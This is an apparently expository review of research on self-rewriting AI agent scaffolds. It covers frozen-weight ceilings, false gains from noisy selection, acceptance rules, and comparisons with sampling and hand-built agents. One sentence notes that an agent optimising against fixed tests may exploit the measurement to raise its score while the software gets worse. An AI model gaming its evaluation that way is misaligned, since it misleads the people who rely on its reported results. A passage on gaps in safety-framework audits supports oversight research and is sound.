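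Persistent memory let the improver keep explanations and plans as well as scores. During one run, it noted that generation 55 had the best accuracy on the papers, at 63%, but was too harsh. Generation 64 was better balanced and scored 61%. Generation 66 had overcorrected. It accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. In its notes, the improver recommended combining generation 55's critical approach with generation 64's balance, and it used these notes when it wrote the next version.

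A memory like this can also preserve mistakes. The agents worked with sets of 100 papers, so the difference between 63% and 61% could easily be chance. If the improver records that difference as a lesson, later versions may keep following it. The collapse at generation 66 is much easier to distinguish from noise.

Some of the knowledge was specific to the task. On the robot task, generation 8 added a list of the variables the simulator had, which stopped failures caused by made-up ones. For the papers, an early version told the model to be rigorous and critical. Later analysis showed this was unreliable, and the agent switched to a checklist of weaknesses followed by fixed decision rules.

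In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues emphasise that nobody asked for the tracker or the memory. But the improver had the information it needed from the start, including earlier results and the iteration count. One hyperagent planned its changes by the iteration count, favouring ambitious ones when more than five iterations remained and cautious ones near the end. In a run of 100 iterations, that rule would favour ambitious changes for nearly the whole run.

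### What a frozen model can find

A particular model won't necessarily write a program just because it can be written in Python. The greedy version of DGM and the version without an archive could also have produced any Python program, but they did much worse than the full version. Using a general language removes one possible obstacle, but it cannot explain why one search succeeds and another stalls.

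Zhang and colleagues point out that every agent in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent, so any path to improvement remains possible with enough computation. But this argument covers only the choice of parent, and the model still has to write the right edit.

Suppose a breakthrough requires one particular edit to one particular agent. If the loop picks that agent one time in ten, and the model then writes the edit one time in a hundred, the breakthrough will take 1,000 iterations on average. At the SWE-bench run's cost per iteration, that would come to about $275,000. If the model would never write the edit, running more iterations would not help.

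Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore consider only the scaffolds that a model can construct, which they call its reachable program space. They think frozen weights plausibly impose an ultimate ceiling, but they warn against assuming that such a system will level off predictably, because the set of programs it can reach may keep growing. For example, a new testing tool might let an agent complete a rewrite that it could not have debugged before.

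The search has so far found features such as line-by-line editing, repeated attempts, checklists and stored notes, which are already familiar in software and agent design. Finding and combining them automatically saves people work, but it is weaker evidence that the same search will keep finding improvements once the familiar ideas run out.

Zhang and colleagues write in *Hyperagents* that their results, obtained with fixed tasks, models and evaluation, "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", which they describe as a long-term goal.

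Progress in the experiments levelled off within a few hundred iterations. The researchers suggest the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible, and propose generating new tasks as the agents improve. But the models were frozen too, so limits on their ability to find improvements could also explain the plateau.

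## The case that the frozen model sets a ceiling

If a frozen model limits which improvements a system can find, the system's score should eventually stop rising, however long the search runs. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues express this idea as a short mathematical argument. They expect such a ceiling, but they don't expect the score to rise steadily toward it.

### Why a bounded score levels off

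Suppose an agent keeps revising its work, and quality runs from 0 to 1. Let V₀ be the starting quality and η_t (eta) the gain in round t. Quality can never pass 1, so all the gains together have to fit into the room left at the start:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

An agent that starts at 0.20 can gain at most 0.80, which is eight gains of 0.10. If the rounds go on forever and each adds something, the gains must shrink toward zero.

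For example, let the first gain be 0.10 and each later gain three quarters of the one before.

| Round | Gain | Quality afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.431 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.473 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.577 |
| limit | 0 | 0.600 |

The gains add up to 0.10 / (1 − 0.75) = 0.40, so quality approaches 0.60. This limit follows from the pattern of the gains, whereas the theorem only shows that quality cannot exceed 1.

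It also doesn't show when quality would level off. If the gains were 0.10, then half of 0.10, then a third of 0.10, and so on, they would shrink toward zero too, but quality would not reach 1 until after nearly 1,700 rounds. A ceiling that takes that many rounds to reach may not matter to anyone with a normal budget.

### What frozen weights add to the argument

The maximum of 1 applies to every system, including one that retrains its model. To connect the ceiling to the weights, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues make two assumptions, which they label M1 and M2:

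- M1: rewriting the scaffold can widen the set of changes the agent can reach, even though the weights stay the same.
- M2: for given weights θ there is a best achievable quality, V*(θ), and no scaffold that the model can construct gets past it.

Their Corollary 4 follows from these. The system levels off at or below V*(θ), and only changing the model's weights or architecture can raise V*(θ). The argument does not cover a scaffold that could retrain its own model.

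M2 alone gives the ceiling, and M1 explains why the path to it may be uneven. In the example above, suppose that after round 4 the agent writes a testing tool that lets it check fixes it could not check before, and the next gain is 0.10 again. If the gains then shrink by the same factor as before, quality ends near 0.87, compared with the 0.60 predicted by extrapolating from the first four rounds.

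A growing scaffold does not guarantee such a jump. An agent can keep adding tools while its score levels off, because each new tool helps less than the last.

### Why they want audits to cover the scaffold

AI developers already test new models inside strong scaffolds before release. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues object to the timing of later tests. They say Google DeepMind's safety framework calls for a new assessment when a post-training run finishes, and Anthropic's calls for one when effective compute has grown fourfold or six months of post-training improvements have accumulated. If an agent rewrites its scaffold between assessments, nothing in the training process prompts a new one.

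OpenAI's framework partly addresses this because it also covers agentic systems that substantially advance the capability frontier, but someone has to decide whether a system meets that description. OpenAI also treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

The researchers propose monitoring whether an agent's scaffold is expanding what the agent can reach. They accept that this would raise false alarms, because an expanding scaffold can still level off. It is also hard to put into practice, because the researchers have no rule for when an action counts as expansion. For example, writing a unit test looks like ordinary work on a task, but running the test can make new fixes checkable. DGM also changes its scaffold in every iteration, so an auditor would need a way to tell the important changes from the rest.

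### Would more agents help?

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that running several agents with different scaffolds and keeping the best answer reaches the ceiling of the best agent and goes no higher. If one agent's best possible fix for a bug has a quality of 0.6 and another's has 0.7, choosing between them gives at most 0.7. Consulting all the agents in every round may reach that limit sooner, because each round can use the largest gain any of them offers.

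They had expected that selection could sometimes beat the best agent. Using Lean, a program that checks proofs, they found a counterexample they had missed.

This result is narrower than it sounds, because the ceiling in the proof is the highest quality an agent can reach on any task, not the share of tasks it solves. Suppose one agent can solve only the first 50 tasks of a 100-task benchmark and another can solve only the other 50. Each agent has a ceiling of 1 because it solves some tasks perfectly, and the pair's ceiling is also 1. But each agent alone scores 50%, while the two together would score 100% if someone could recognise the correct answers. More agents can therefore raise a benchmark score even though they never improve on the best available answer to any one task.

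A system usually needs a reliable test to recognise the correct answer. Without one, it can take a majority vote among agents, which gets every task right only if fewer than half the agents fail on each task. If three agents each fail a different one of three tasks, each scores 67% alone, but voting scores 100%. If all three fail the same task, voting also scores 67%.

To see which case is closer to practice, the researchers compared 30 workers on 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. They counted failures rather than holding a vote. On 23 of the 55 tasks (42%), at least half the workers failed, and on at least one task all 30 failed.

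The average worker failed 36% of the tasks, so voting would have been no better than using a typical worker. Voting might look worse, mostly because the workers included both a strong model and a weak one. Among the workers that used the stronger model, the vote and the average worker both failed about 15% of the tasks.

This is a weak test of whether different agents make different mistakes. All 30 workers used one of two models from the same company, with three kinds of feedback and five repeats of each combination. The mistakes of agents built on models from different companies might overlap less, but the experiment did not test this.

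### Agents and people both slow down

The 30 workers come from an experiment in which Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave a simple coding agent, mini-swe-agent, up to four rounds to fix each bug. They ran it with Claude Sonnet and with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Between rounds, the agent received either no information about its last attempt, the previous patch, or that patch and a list of tests that still failed.

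| | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain, Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |
| Average gain, Haiku | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Unsolved attempts that improved, Sonnet | 42% | 36% | 22% |
| Unsolved attempts that improved, Haiku | 16% | 7% | 9% |

The first two rows cover all tasks, measured by the best result so far. They exaggerate the slowdown because a solved task adds a gain of zero in every later round. The last two rows, from the runs in which the agent saw the failing tests, leave out solved tasks. They still show a decline, but they are also biased, because the bugs that remain after three rounds are harder than the ones the agent fixed immediately.

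The choice of model mattered much more than the kind of feedback. Sonnet solved 85–89% of the tasks and Haiku 44–49%, counting a task as solved if at least 60% of its tests passed. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect of feedback. The tasks were probably easier than SWE-bench Lite as a whole, because the researchers left out two large projects, Django and SymPy, that their own scoring program could not handle.

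The main limitation of these results as evidence about self-rewriting systems is that the scaffold stayed the same from round to round. The agent revised an answer but could not keep a new tool for the next task. The results fit the claim that revision slows down when what the agent can do is fixed, but they cannot show what happens when the agent changes its scaffold.

The same paper looks at 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. A session is a run of saved changes, or commits, made with AI less than four hours apart. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the number of lines changed fell as the session went on. In a fitted model, the typical commit was about 77% of the size of the one before.

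The researchers found the same pattern in 9,395 sessions from the company's programmers in 2021 and 2022, before they used AI tools, where the figure was 86%. People also make large changes first and polish afterwards, so the decline doesn't have to mean that an agent with a fixed model is running out of reachable improvements. The number of changed lines is also a poor measure of improvement, since a one-line fix can matter more than a new file.

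The researchers tried one test more specific to their theory. If a stronger model can achieve more, more of the code written in its sessions might be kept. They divided the net change in lines by the total number of lines added and deleted, and got about 0.55 for both Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet. This does not show that the models were equally capable, because developers had chosen the models themselves and often used Opus for planning, and it leaves the cause of the slowdown open.

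### Plateaus in self-rewriting systems

Hyperagents are closer to the case in question because they rewrite their scaffolds, and they also levelled off within a few hundred iterations. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the fixed tasks and scoring caused this, but other explanations are possible.

Reviewers often disagree, so some of the conferences' decisions in the paper-acceptance task are close to arbitrary, and no agent could predict them all from the text. The best hyperagents had a median accuracy of 71% on the test papers. If the arbitrary decisions limit accuracy to, say, 80%, a better model would soon level off too.

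Improvement can also slow down because the easy gains come first. In runs of 200 iterations on grading solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems, hyperagents went from zero to a median of 61%. The first agent had scored zero because of the format of its answers, as on the paper-acceptance task, so fixing the format could bring a large gain. Later changes had to improve the grading itself. Zhang and colleagues note that going from 0.7 to 0.8 is usually harder than going from 0.0 to 0.1.

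Zhang and colleagues, who built the DGM, write that the system is "inherently limited by the capabilities of the underlying FM" (foundation model). They leave open whether the system would keep improving beyond 80 iterations, and they expect further progress to require better reasoning and more efficient use of computation.

This is a judgement from people who are otherwise optimistic about the approach, and they did not measure the limit. But it means that both groups of researchers expect a frozen model to hold a system back at some point, and they disagree only about how much a scaffold can add before then.

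### Nobody has measured the limit

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say that nobody has measured either of their assumptions. M2 is harder to test because V*(θ) covers every scaffold the model could construct, including ones no search has found.

A model's performance on its own is a poor guide to that limit. A model that often gets long multiplications wrong may still be able to write a calculator that always gets them right. The first DGM agent solved 20.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, but the model's limit was at least 30 percentage points higher. A successful search shows that the limit is at least as high as the score it reached, while an unsuccessful one may only mean that the search was poor.

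M2 is also nearly uninformative by itself on a scale that stops at 1, because there is always some limit and it might be 1. If a frozen model could write a scaffold that solves every task in a benchmark, its weights would set no meaningful ceiling on that benchmark. The score would still level off as it approached 100%, as it would for a system that retrained its model every day. Both sides should therefore expect a flattening curve, so it cannot settle the argument between them.

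M2 becomes a stronger claim for a quantity with no maximum, such as the number of transactions a program handles per second, because the theorem no longer forces the gains to shrink. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues still expect a plateau, because an agent that keeps optimising against the same tests will overfit to them and the remaining problems will get harder. They do not prove these reasons. They also mention that an agent may learn to exploit the measurement, which could raise the score while the software gets worse.

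### An experiment that changes only the scaffold

To test their hypothesis, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose holding the model fixed and giving it four scaffolds in turn:

- S0: no tools.
- S1: the agent can run tests.
- S2: it can also search the code.
- S3: it can write new tools during a run and keep them for later rounds.

The researchers would give every scaffold the same tasks and run every round even after the agent had solved the task, which would remove the bias in their own experiment. They would record the gain in each round and the coverage, which is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts.

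Coverage helps distinguish solving tasks more reliably from solving new ones. If a new scaffold raises an agent's success rate on a task from one attempt in ten to nine in ten, the agent's ordinary score goes up, but the task was already within reach. If the agent goes from no successes in 100 attempts to several, the scaffold has probably made a new task reachable.

The hypothesis predicts that coverage will level off within each of the first three scaffolds, with a higher plateau when a scaffold adds new reach. Only S3 could raise its own plateau during a run. If coverage is the same for all four, M1 is wrong for these scaffolds, and checking the model alone would have missed nothing. The paper proposes this experiment but does not run it.

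Other researchers have held the model fixed and compared scaffolds built by people. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the model 2.7%, and the task 32%. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models in three scaffolds more elaborate than mini-swe-agent, and none of those scaffolds beat it on first attempts.

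Scaffolds seem to matter more on some other tasks. According to *Mingbird* (2026), *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found differences of up to 28 points between scaffolds using the same model on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. But these comparisons measure how often an agent succeeds, not whether a scaffold lets it do tasks it otherwise couldn't.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, come much closer to the proposed test. They froze the weights of the model that solved the tasks, had Claude Opus 5 rewrite its scaffold, and measured coverage before and after. As a stronger reference, they also ran the original scaffold with either a larger model or the same model with more reasoning.

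| Tasks | Attempts per task | Original scaffold | Rewritten scaffold | Stronger reference, original scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench (predicting criminal charges) | 64 | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| HotpotQA, hard questions | 128 | 70.7% | 70.7–73.2% | 78.0% |
| AppWorld, hard tasks | 128 | 82.5% | 88.9–92.1% | 92.1% |

On LawBench, the rewrite raised single-attempt success from 18.9% to 44.0%, above the larger model's 28.0%. But coverage rose by only three tasks out of 100, because the agent gained seven tasks and lost four. Most of the rise in single-attempt success came from solving the same tasks more reliably.

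A question from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, shows how a rewritten scaffold can help a frozen model reach information it previously missed. The question concerned the producer of the film *Blow Out*, and answering it required the article on George Litto. The original scaffold used the question itself as its second search query and never found the article in 128 attempts. The rewritten scaffold, with the same model weights, searched for the name it had just learned. It found the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. This supports M1, at least for tasks where a scaffold can bring in information that the model lacks.

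The hard questions as a group showed little sign of this. All 40 scaffolds from one run stayed below the larger model at every number of attempts. When Kim and colleagues gave hard questions more weight in the search, success on one attempt rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, but coverage stayed at 73.2%. In a separate comparison over all the questions, allowing three times as many model calls and more searches did not raise coverage either.

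That is what we would expect if the small model set a ceiling. However, the percentages suggest there were only 41 hard questions, in which case the larger model solved just two more than the better of the two rewritten scaffolds. The search also covered only 40 scaffolds, a tiny fraction of the programs somebody could write.

Results were more encouraging for scaffolds on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps. The rewrites helped agents solve roughly four to six more of the 63 hard tasks. The stronger reference was the same model with more reasoning, so matching it does not show whether new weights would go further.

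The scaffolds in this study came from a different and probably much stronger model than the ones that used them. The results therefore show that a better scaffold can extend what a frozen model can do, but not that the model could have written that scaffold itself. Kim and colleagues compared finished scaffolds and did not track gains from round to round. None of their comparisons tests S3, in which the agent builds its own tools and keeps them as it works.

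## The case that rising scores need not mean self-improvement

The optimists and the sceptics about frozen models disagree over how far a score can rise. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) raise a different issue in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. They argue that a high score for the final agent is evidence about that agent, but papers on self-improvement often make further claims about the process that produced it. They don't argue that the gains are false.

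They distinguish five claims:

- Product: the final system beats the first one on tasks that played no part in the search.
- Accumulation: scores on such tasks keep rising from round to round.
- Repeatability: running the whole loop again from the same start produces gains again.
- Improver gain: a later improver produces better successors than an earlier one, given the same starting system and budget.
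- Compounding: the improver gains themselves grow over time.

A loop whose improver never changes can still produce a better agent, with gains that accumulate and repeat, and Chen and colleagues think many useful systems are like this. Showing that the improver itself got better takes a separate experiment, the swap test. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rising SWE-bench score is mainly evidence that it produced a better agent, and the evidence would be stronger if the search had not also used those tasks.

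### A loop in which nothing improves

Chen and colleagues describe a "null loop" to show how far a score can mislead. The loop tests a starting agent and then N proposed replacements on the same tasks, accepting any proposal that scores higher than the current agent. All the agents are equally good, so their scores differ only by luck.

The loop still accepts changes. The first proposal has a one in two chance of scoring higher than the starting agent. The loop accepts the second only if it has the best score of the three agents so far, which has a chance of one in three. The expected number of accepted changes is therefore

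1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/(N + 1)

This comes to 2.9 for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000. Over 99 proposals, a chart of the current agent's score would rise about four times and never fall, because the loop rejects any lower score.

The false gain grows with the noise in the scores. If that noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest of 100 scores, one from the starting agent and 99 from proposals, is on average 2.51σ above the true value.

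Suppose every agent has a 30% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, independently of the others. The standard deviation of a score is then √(0.3 × 0.7 / 60), or about 0.059, and the expected false gain is 2.51 × 0.059, or about 15 percentage points. The measured score would typically rise from 30% to about 45%, but the final agent's expected score on new tasks would still be 30%.

Keeping weaker agents in an archive doesn't remove the problem. If people pick the highest scorer at the end of the run, its score is still the maximum of 100 noisy scores.

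Luck of this size cannot plausibly explain all of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain on SWE-bench. With 80 proposals, 60 tasks and a true success rate of 20%, the same calculation gives a false gain of 12 or 13 points. The system's best agents were also tested on 200 tasks, which reduces the noise. On Polyglot, though, about 7 points of the winning agent's apparent 24-point gain disappeared on the full benchmark.

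### Why shared tasks change the figure

The calculation assumes that each agent's luck is independent of the others'. In a real search, the agents usually face the same tasks, and some tasks are easy or hard for all of them. An unusually hard set lowers every score, so it doesn't help one agent beat another.

Suppose that, of the 60 tasks, every agent always solves 12, never solves 36, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 12. The average success rate is still 30%, but only those last 12 tasks can make the agents' scores differ. The standard deviation falls to about 0.029 and the expected false gain to about 7 points. If all the agents solved exactly the same tasks every time, the loop would accept nothing and show no gain.

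Other features of a real search can make the false gain larger. For example, an improver that reads the results of failed tasks can write code that suits those particular tasks, which raises the score on them by more than luck would. Chen and colleagues therefore offer the null loop as a reference point rather than an upper limit on the false gain.

### Gains that shrank on new tasks

Chen and colleagues found 24 studies whose own experiments include gains that carried over only partly, or not at all, to a separate test. Selection luck, where a candidate is picked partly because it happened to score well, is easiest to see in Athanor, a system that automates research on training methods. When its developers re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates, 19 had a first score above the average of their later scores. If the candidates had not been picked for scoring well, the first score would normally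 be higher about half the time.

A search can also overfit to the tasks it uses. In experiments with RRSI, a system that evolves scaffolds, a version without safeguards against overfitting scored 92.8 on the search tasks, the highest of any version. On different kinds of tasks it averaged 40.3, within a point of the original scaffold's average.

The Mendel Gödel Machine kept more of its gain on new benchmarks. Its accuracy rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 Polyglot tasks used in the search, and the resulting scaffold gained 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual, neither of which the search had used. These gains are real, though they may be smaller than the Polyglot gain partly because the new benchmarks pose a different kind of problem, and not only because of luck or overfitting.

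*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares scaffolds found by two search systems, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, with scaffolds that a model wrote independently, without building on earlier ones. The tasks came from AIME, a US maths competition. Accuracy fell by more than 10% between the problems used to choose a scaffold and the later problems used to test it, for every search method, including independent sampling. It fell by only about 5% for a hand-designed majority vote. Some of the drop is explained if the later problems were harder, as they probably were. But the independent scaffolds could not have learned from earlier results, so picking a winner from noisy scores is a likely cause of their larger drop.

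### How often papers report the stronger evidence

Chen and colleagues searched arXiv, a server for research papers, for titles and abstracts that mention recursive self-improvement, to find out how well the papers support their claims. There were 173 such papers by 17 October 2026, and the researchers read 124 of them in full. Of those, 114 ran and evaluated an improvement loop. In 90 of the 114, the authors called their own system recursively self-improving.

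They then recorded which evaluations each paper reported. Some of the 90 studies cover systems that train new weights, so the results are not only about frozen-model agents. The table also gives figures for a random sample checked by people and for 20 well-known works on self-improvement chosen in an earlier survey.

| Evidence reported | 90 studies | Human-checked sample | 20 well-known works |
|---|---|---|---|
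| Test on tasks unused for any selection | 60% | 45% (of 22) | 45% |
| At least two runs of the full loop, each with a separate test | 22% | 14% (of 22) | 25% |
| Comparison at a matched budget | 37% | 34% (of 29) | 20% |

Most of the 90 studies tested the final system on something beyond the tasks that guided the search. The share is 60% by a stricter standard and 90% by a looser one, which counts 27 more studies. In 14 of those 27, the researchers also used the test tasks to make a choice, such as which version to report. Another 5 kept only part of the headline test separate, and 8 did not explain how the test tasks related to the search.

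The human-checked figures are probably more reliable. An AI assistant first proposed all the codes. A person who had not seen them then coded 30 randomly chosen studies. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which codes were the AI's, and sided with the person 174 times. The AI had too often coded test tasks as separate from the search, so the true share of studies that kept them separate is probably below 60%.

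The count of repeated runs is more reliable, because the two sets of codes agreed on it for 97% of the studies. But the 14% is only 3 of 22 studies, and one more would raise it to 18%.

Chen and colleagues' data include six systems described earlier. They found that STOP, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents were tested on tasks not used in development. They found partial separation between development and test tasks for ADAS and the Darwin Gödel Machine, and no test beyond the development tasks for SICA. Only STOP and Hyperagents had repeated runs with separate tests, and only Gödel Agent had a comparison at an explicitly matched budget.

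If a study leaves out a test, the system might still have passed it. Repeating a whole run can be expensive, and researchers who claim only to have built a better agent don't need to show that their search works every time. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that they have not shown that current loops fail to improve systems.

### Held-out tasks and stricter acceptance rules

The simplest answer to the null loop is a test on tasks that the search never used. The test works only if the scoring is unbiased, because a judge with the same biases as the search's judge can reward the same faults. People also have to avoid choosing a version by its score on this test, because that makes the test part of the search.

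Researchers can also measure the false gain directly by running the same loop with shuffled feedback or with changes that cannot help. Only 19% of the 90 studies reported such a control.

Using more tasks reduces the noise. With 2,000 tasks instead of 60, the false gain in the earlier example falls from about 15 points to 2.6. But at the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost per task, testing one agent on 2,000 tasks would have cost nearly $12,000.

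*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance rule called REUSE for loops that test every version on the same tasks. The rule limits the chance that a run accepts even one change that does not improve the system (a false promotion). The improver may use separate development data freely, but all it learns from the evaluation tasks is which proposals the loop accepted.

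For pass-or-fail tasks, REUSE counts only those where the new and current versions get different results. If the new version is no better, it should win at most about half of them. REUSE then calculates the chance that fair coin tosses would give at least as many wins as the new version got. For a version that wins eight tasks and loses none, that chance is (1/2)⁸, or about 0.004.

This number has to fall below a threshold that shrinks during the run. In round t, after p promotions and with K proposals per round, each comparison has an error allowance of

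δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

α is the accepted chance of any false promotion during the run, for example 5%. C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways p promotions could have been spread across the earlier rounds, and K^p is the number of ways the loop could have chosen which proposals to promote in those rounds. The remaining factor of K covers the choice among the current proposals.

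The count of possible histories accounts for the improver adapting to earlier decisions. Ordinary corrections for repeated testing assume that it doesn't adapt. Under REUSE, the improver can learn about the evaluation tasks only through those decisions, so counting every possible sequence of them covers everything it could have learned.

The protection requires a lot of data. Suppose the loop makes one proposal per round, α is 5%, and half of each allowance goes to the acceptance test, with the rest used to estimate the size of the gain. In the first round, a new version that still solves every task the old one solved must also solve at least 8 that the old one failed. In round 80, after five promotions, it must solve at least 48. On a 60-task benchmark, an agent that starts at 20% has only 48 unsolved tasks. Five real improvements would leave fewer than that, so by round 80 no further change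 could pass.

Sun and colleagues tested the rule with evaluation sets of 2,000 and 10,000 examples. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed changes to a conventional machine-learning program that identifies types of forest cover. They did 30 runs with each size of evaluation set, and each run lasted 200 rounds with up to eight proposals per round. They judged the accepted changes on another 50,000 examples that no method had used.

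With 2,000 examples, up to 20.7% of promotions under the existing methods were false, compared with none under REUSE. A rule that promoted the highest scorer in each round made 75 false promotions across the 30 runs, yet it improved accuracy by 7.04 points, compared with 7.02 for REUSE. The false promotions did almost no harm to the final product, but counting every accepted change as an improvement would have overstated the number of improvements.

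A simpler rule split the error allowance evenly over all 1,600 possible comparisons. It also avoided false promotions but gained only 2.35 points. REUSE is less strict than this rule at the start, when large improvements are probably easiest to find.

The experiment did not involve agents or scaffolds. A system like the Darwin Gödel Machine would need a second set of tasks to learn from, because under REUSE its diagnosis step could not read the hidden tests.

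### Would plain sampling have done as well?

Even a real gain on new tasks may have little to do with the self-rewriting if using the same computation another way would have helped as much. The natural comparison is best-of-N sampling, in which the original agent tries a task N times and a test or a judge picks one attempt.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Apart from a single attempt with the original scaffold, each method was allowed five attempts or rounds per task. The table gives average scores for the three models, with and without access to the benchmark's tests.

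| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Independent attempts, then pick one | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Repeated revision of the solution | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| One scaffold evolved across all the tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| A scaffold rewritten separately for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% |

Independent attempts had the best average in both cases. But the 82.0% is hard to compare with the evolved scaffold's 69.7%, because the tests were used to select a successful attempt whenever there was one among the five. When Wang and colleagues also counted any success in five attempts for the evolved scaffold, it reached 79.0%, much closer but still lower.

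The comparison also leaves out a possible advantage of scaffold evolution. People can reuse an evolved scaffold on new tasks without repeating the search, while sampling has to start again on each one. Wang and colleagues tested this by evolving scaffolds on 45 tasks, picking the best using 10 more, and testing those on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

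This is direct evidence that a scaffold's gains may not carry over, but it comes from one evolution method with a small search budget and only 34 test tasks. Wang and colleagues also suggest that Terminal-Bench scores may not depend much on the scaffold, because a basic prompt and a command line are enough for most of the tasks the models can solve.

When an evolved scaffold carries over, its value depends on how much people use it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search cost about as much as 3,800 attempts at SWE-bench tasks. If its final agent saved one attempt per task and cost no more to run, the search would pay for itself after about 3,800 tasks. Breaking even would take longer in practice because the better agents cost more to run. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that scaffold optimisation is worthwhile only if the search costs far less than methods that test a whole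 population of candidates.

A larger search doesn't guarantee a better result either. In *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026), two methods for evolving scaffolds, Self-Harness and Meta-Harness, scored below the starting scaffold in 12 of 24 comparisons, by about ten points in the worst case. Self-Harness ran the most trials of any method in the study but did not get the best scores.

Rewriting the scaffold worked much better when Wang and colleagues tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. With 2,000 actions per game, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could rewrite its scaffold as it played, compared with 43.3 when it could only revise its approach within a fixed scaffold. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. On another set of long games, from the EdgeBench benchmark, rewriting raised the average score by 13%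 with Claude Opus 4.8 and by 8.5% with GPT-5.4.

Some of the ARC-AGI-3 gain came from tools that the agents wrote, such as one that compares successive frames of a game. When the agents could update only their memory, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.3. These results make it hard to argue that scaffold rewriting is just a form of retrying. But each scaffold was made for a single game, and the researchers did not test it on other games or compare it with independent attempts.

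A search can also beat independent sampling when the model learns from earlier results. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 propose better ways to train a small language model in a fixed time. They compared sampling up to 240 ideas independently with a search that produced three batches of 80, where GPT-5 saw the results of earlier batches before writing the next. The two methods started out about equal, but the search was clearly ahead from the second batch onwards.

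More attempts cannot explain that difference, because both versions had the same number of ideas. But the search looked for training methods, not a better scaffold for GPT-5, and its designers fixed the procedure in advance. So feedback can make a search more productive without making the improver any better. GPT-5's progress also levelled off early when the search ran for longer.

The result may depend on the problem and the model. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 search procedures on 12 combinations of models and maths problems, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. The baseline was a simple search that always continued from the best solution so far. When the procedures had equal numbers of outputs, none was reliably best across the combinations, and elaborate evolutionary searches generally did worse than simpler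 ones.

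## Do self-built scaffolds beat hand-built ones?

Whether self-built scaffolds win depends on which hand-built agents they are compared with. Self-rewriting systems usually beat the simple agents they start from by a wide margin. Against good open-source agents that use the same model, they have performed about equally well or slightly better. Comparisons with systems that experts have tuned are rare, and their results are mixed.

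### A simple starting agent is easy to beat

On SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) started with an agent that solved 20.0% of the tasks and ended with one that solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot set, its score a little more than doubled, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Its first and last agents used the same models, so the gains came from the scaffold. But Zhang and colleagues had deliberately made the first agent basic. OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, solved 51.0% of the same SWE-bench tasks with the same model, so the DGM's search mostly caught up with what engineers had already achieved.

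Some starting scores are low for reasons that have little to do with ability. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues report a rise from 0.0 to 0.710 on the paper-acceptance task, where the first agent failed only because its answers were in the wrong format. An agent that fixed the format and guessed would get about half the papers right, so the improvement in judging papers is closer to 0.2 than to 0.7. On the robot task, the first agent scored 0.060 because its formulas usually contained variables that did not exist or did not train the robot to do anything useful.

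### DGM against OpenHands and Aider

When the comparison was made, on 16 April 2025, OpenHands had the highest score of any open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. It solved 53.0% of all 500 tasks and 51.0% of the 200 that DGM used. DGM's best agent solved 50.0% of the 200, two tasks fewer. Running either agent again could easily reverse a difference that small, so Zhang and colleagues are fair to call the two "comparable".

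The 200 tasks come from only three projects, with 153 from Django, so they are not a typical sample of the benchmark. DGM also used these tasks to choose between agents, and its diagnosis step read the hidden tests for some of them. OpenHands's developers could see their results on the public benchmark too, so neither score comes from completely fresh tasks. But DGM's best agent was the one with the highest score among dozens on these particular tasks, which probably inflated its score more.

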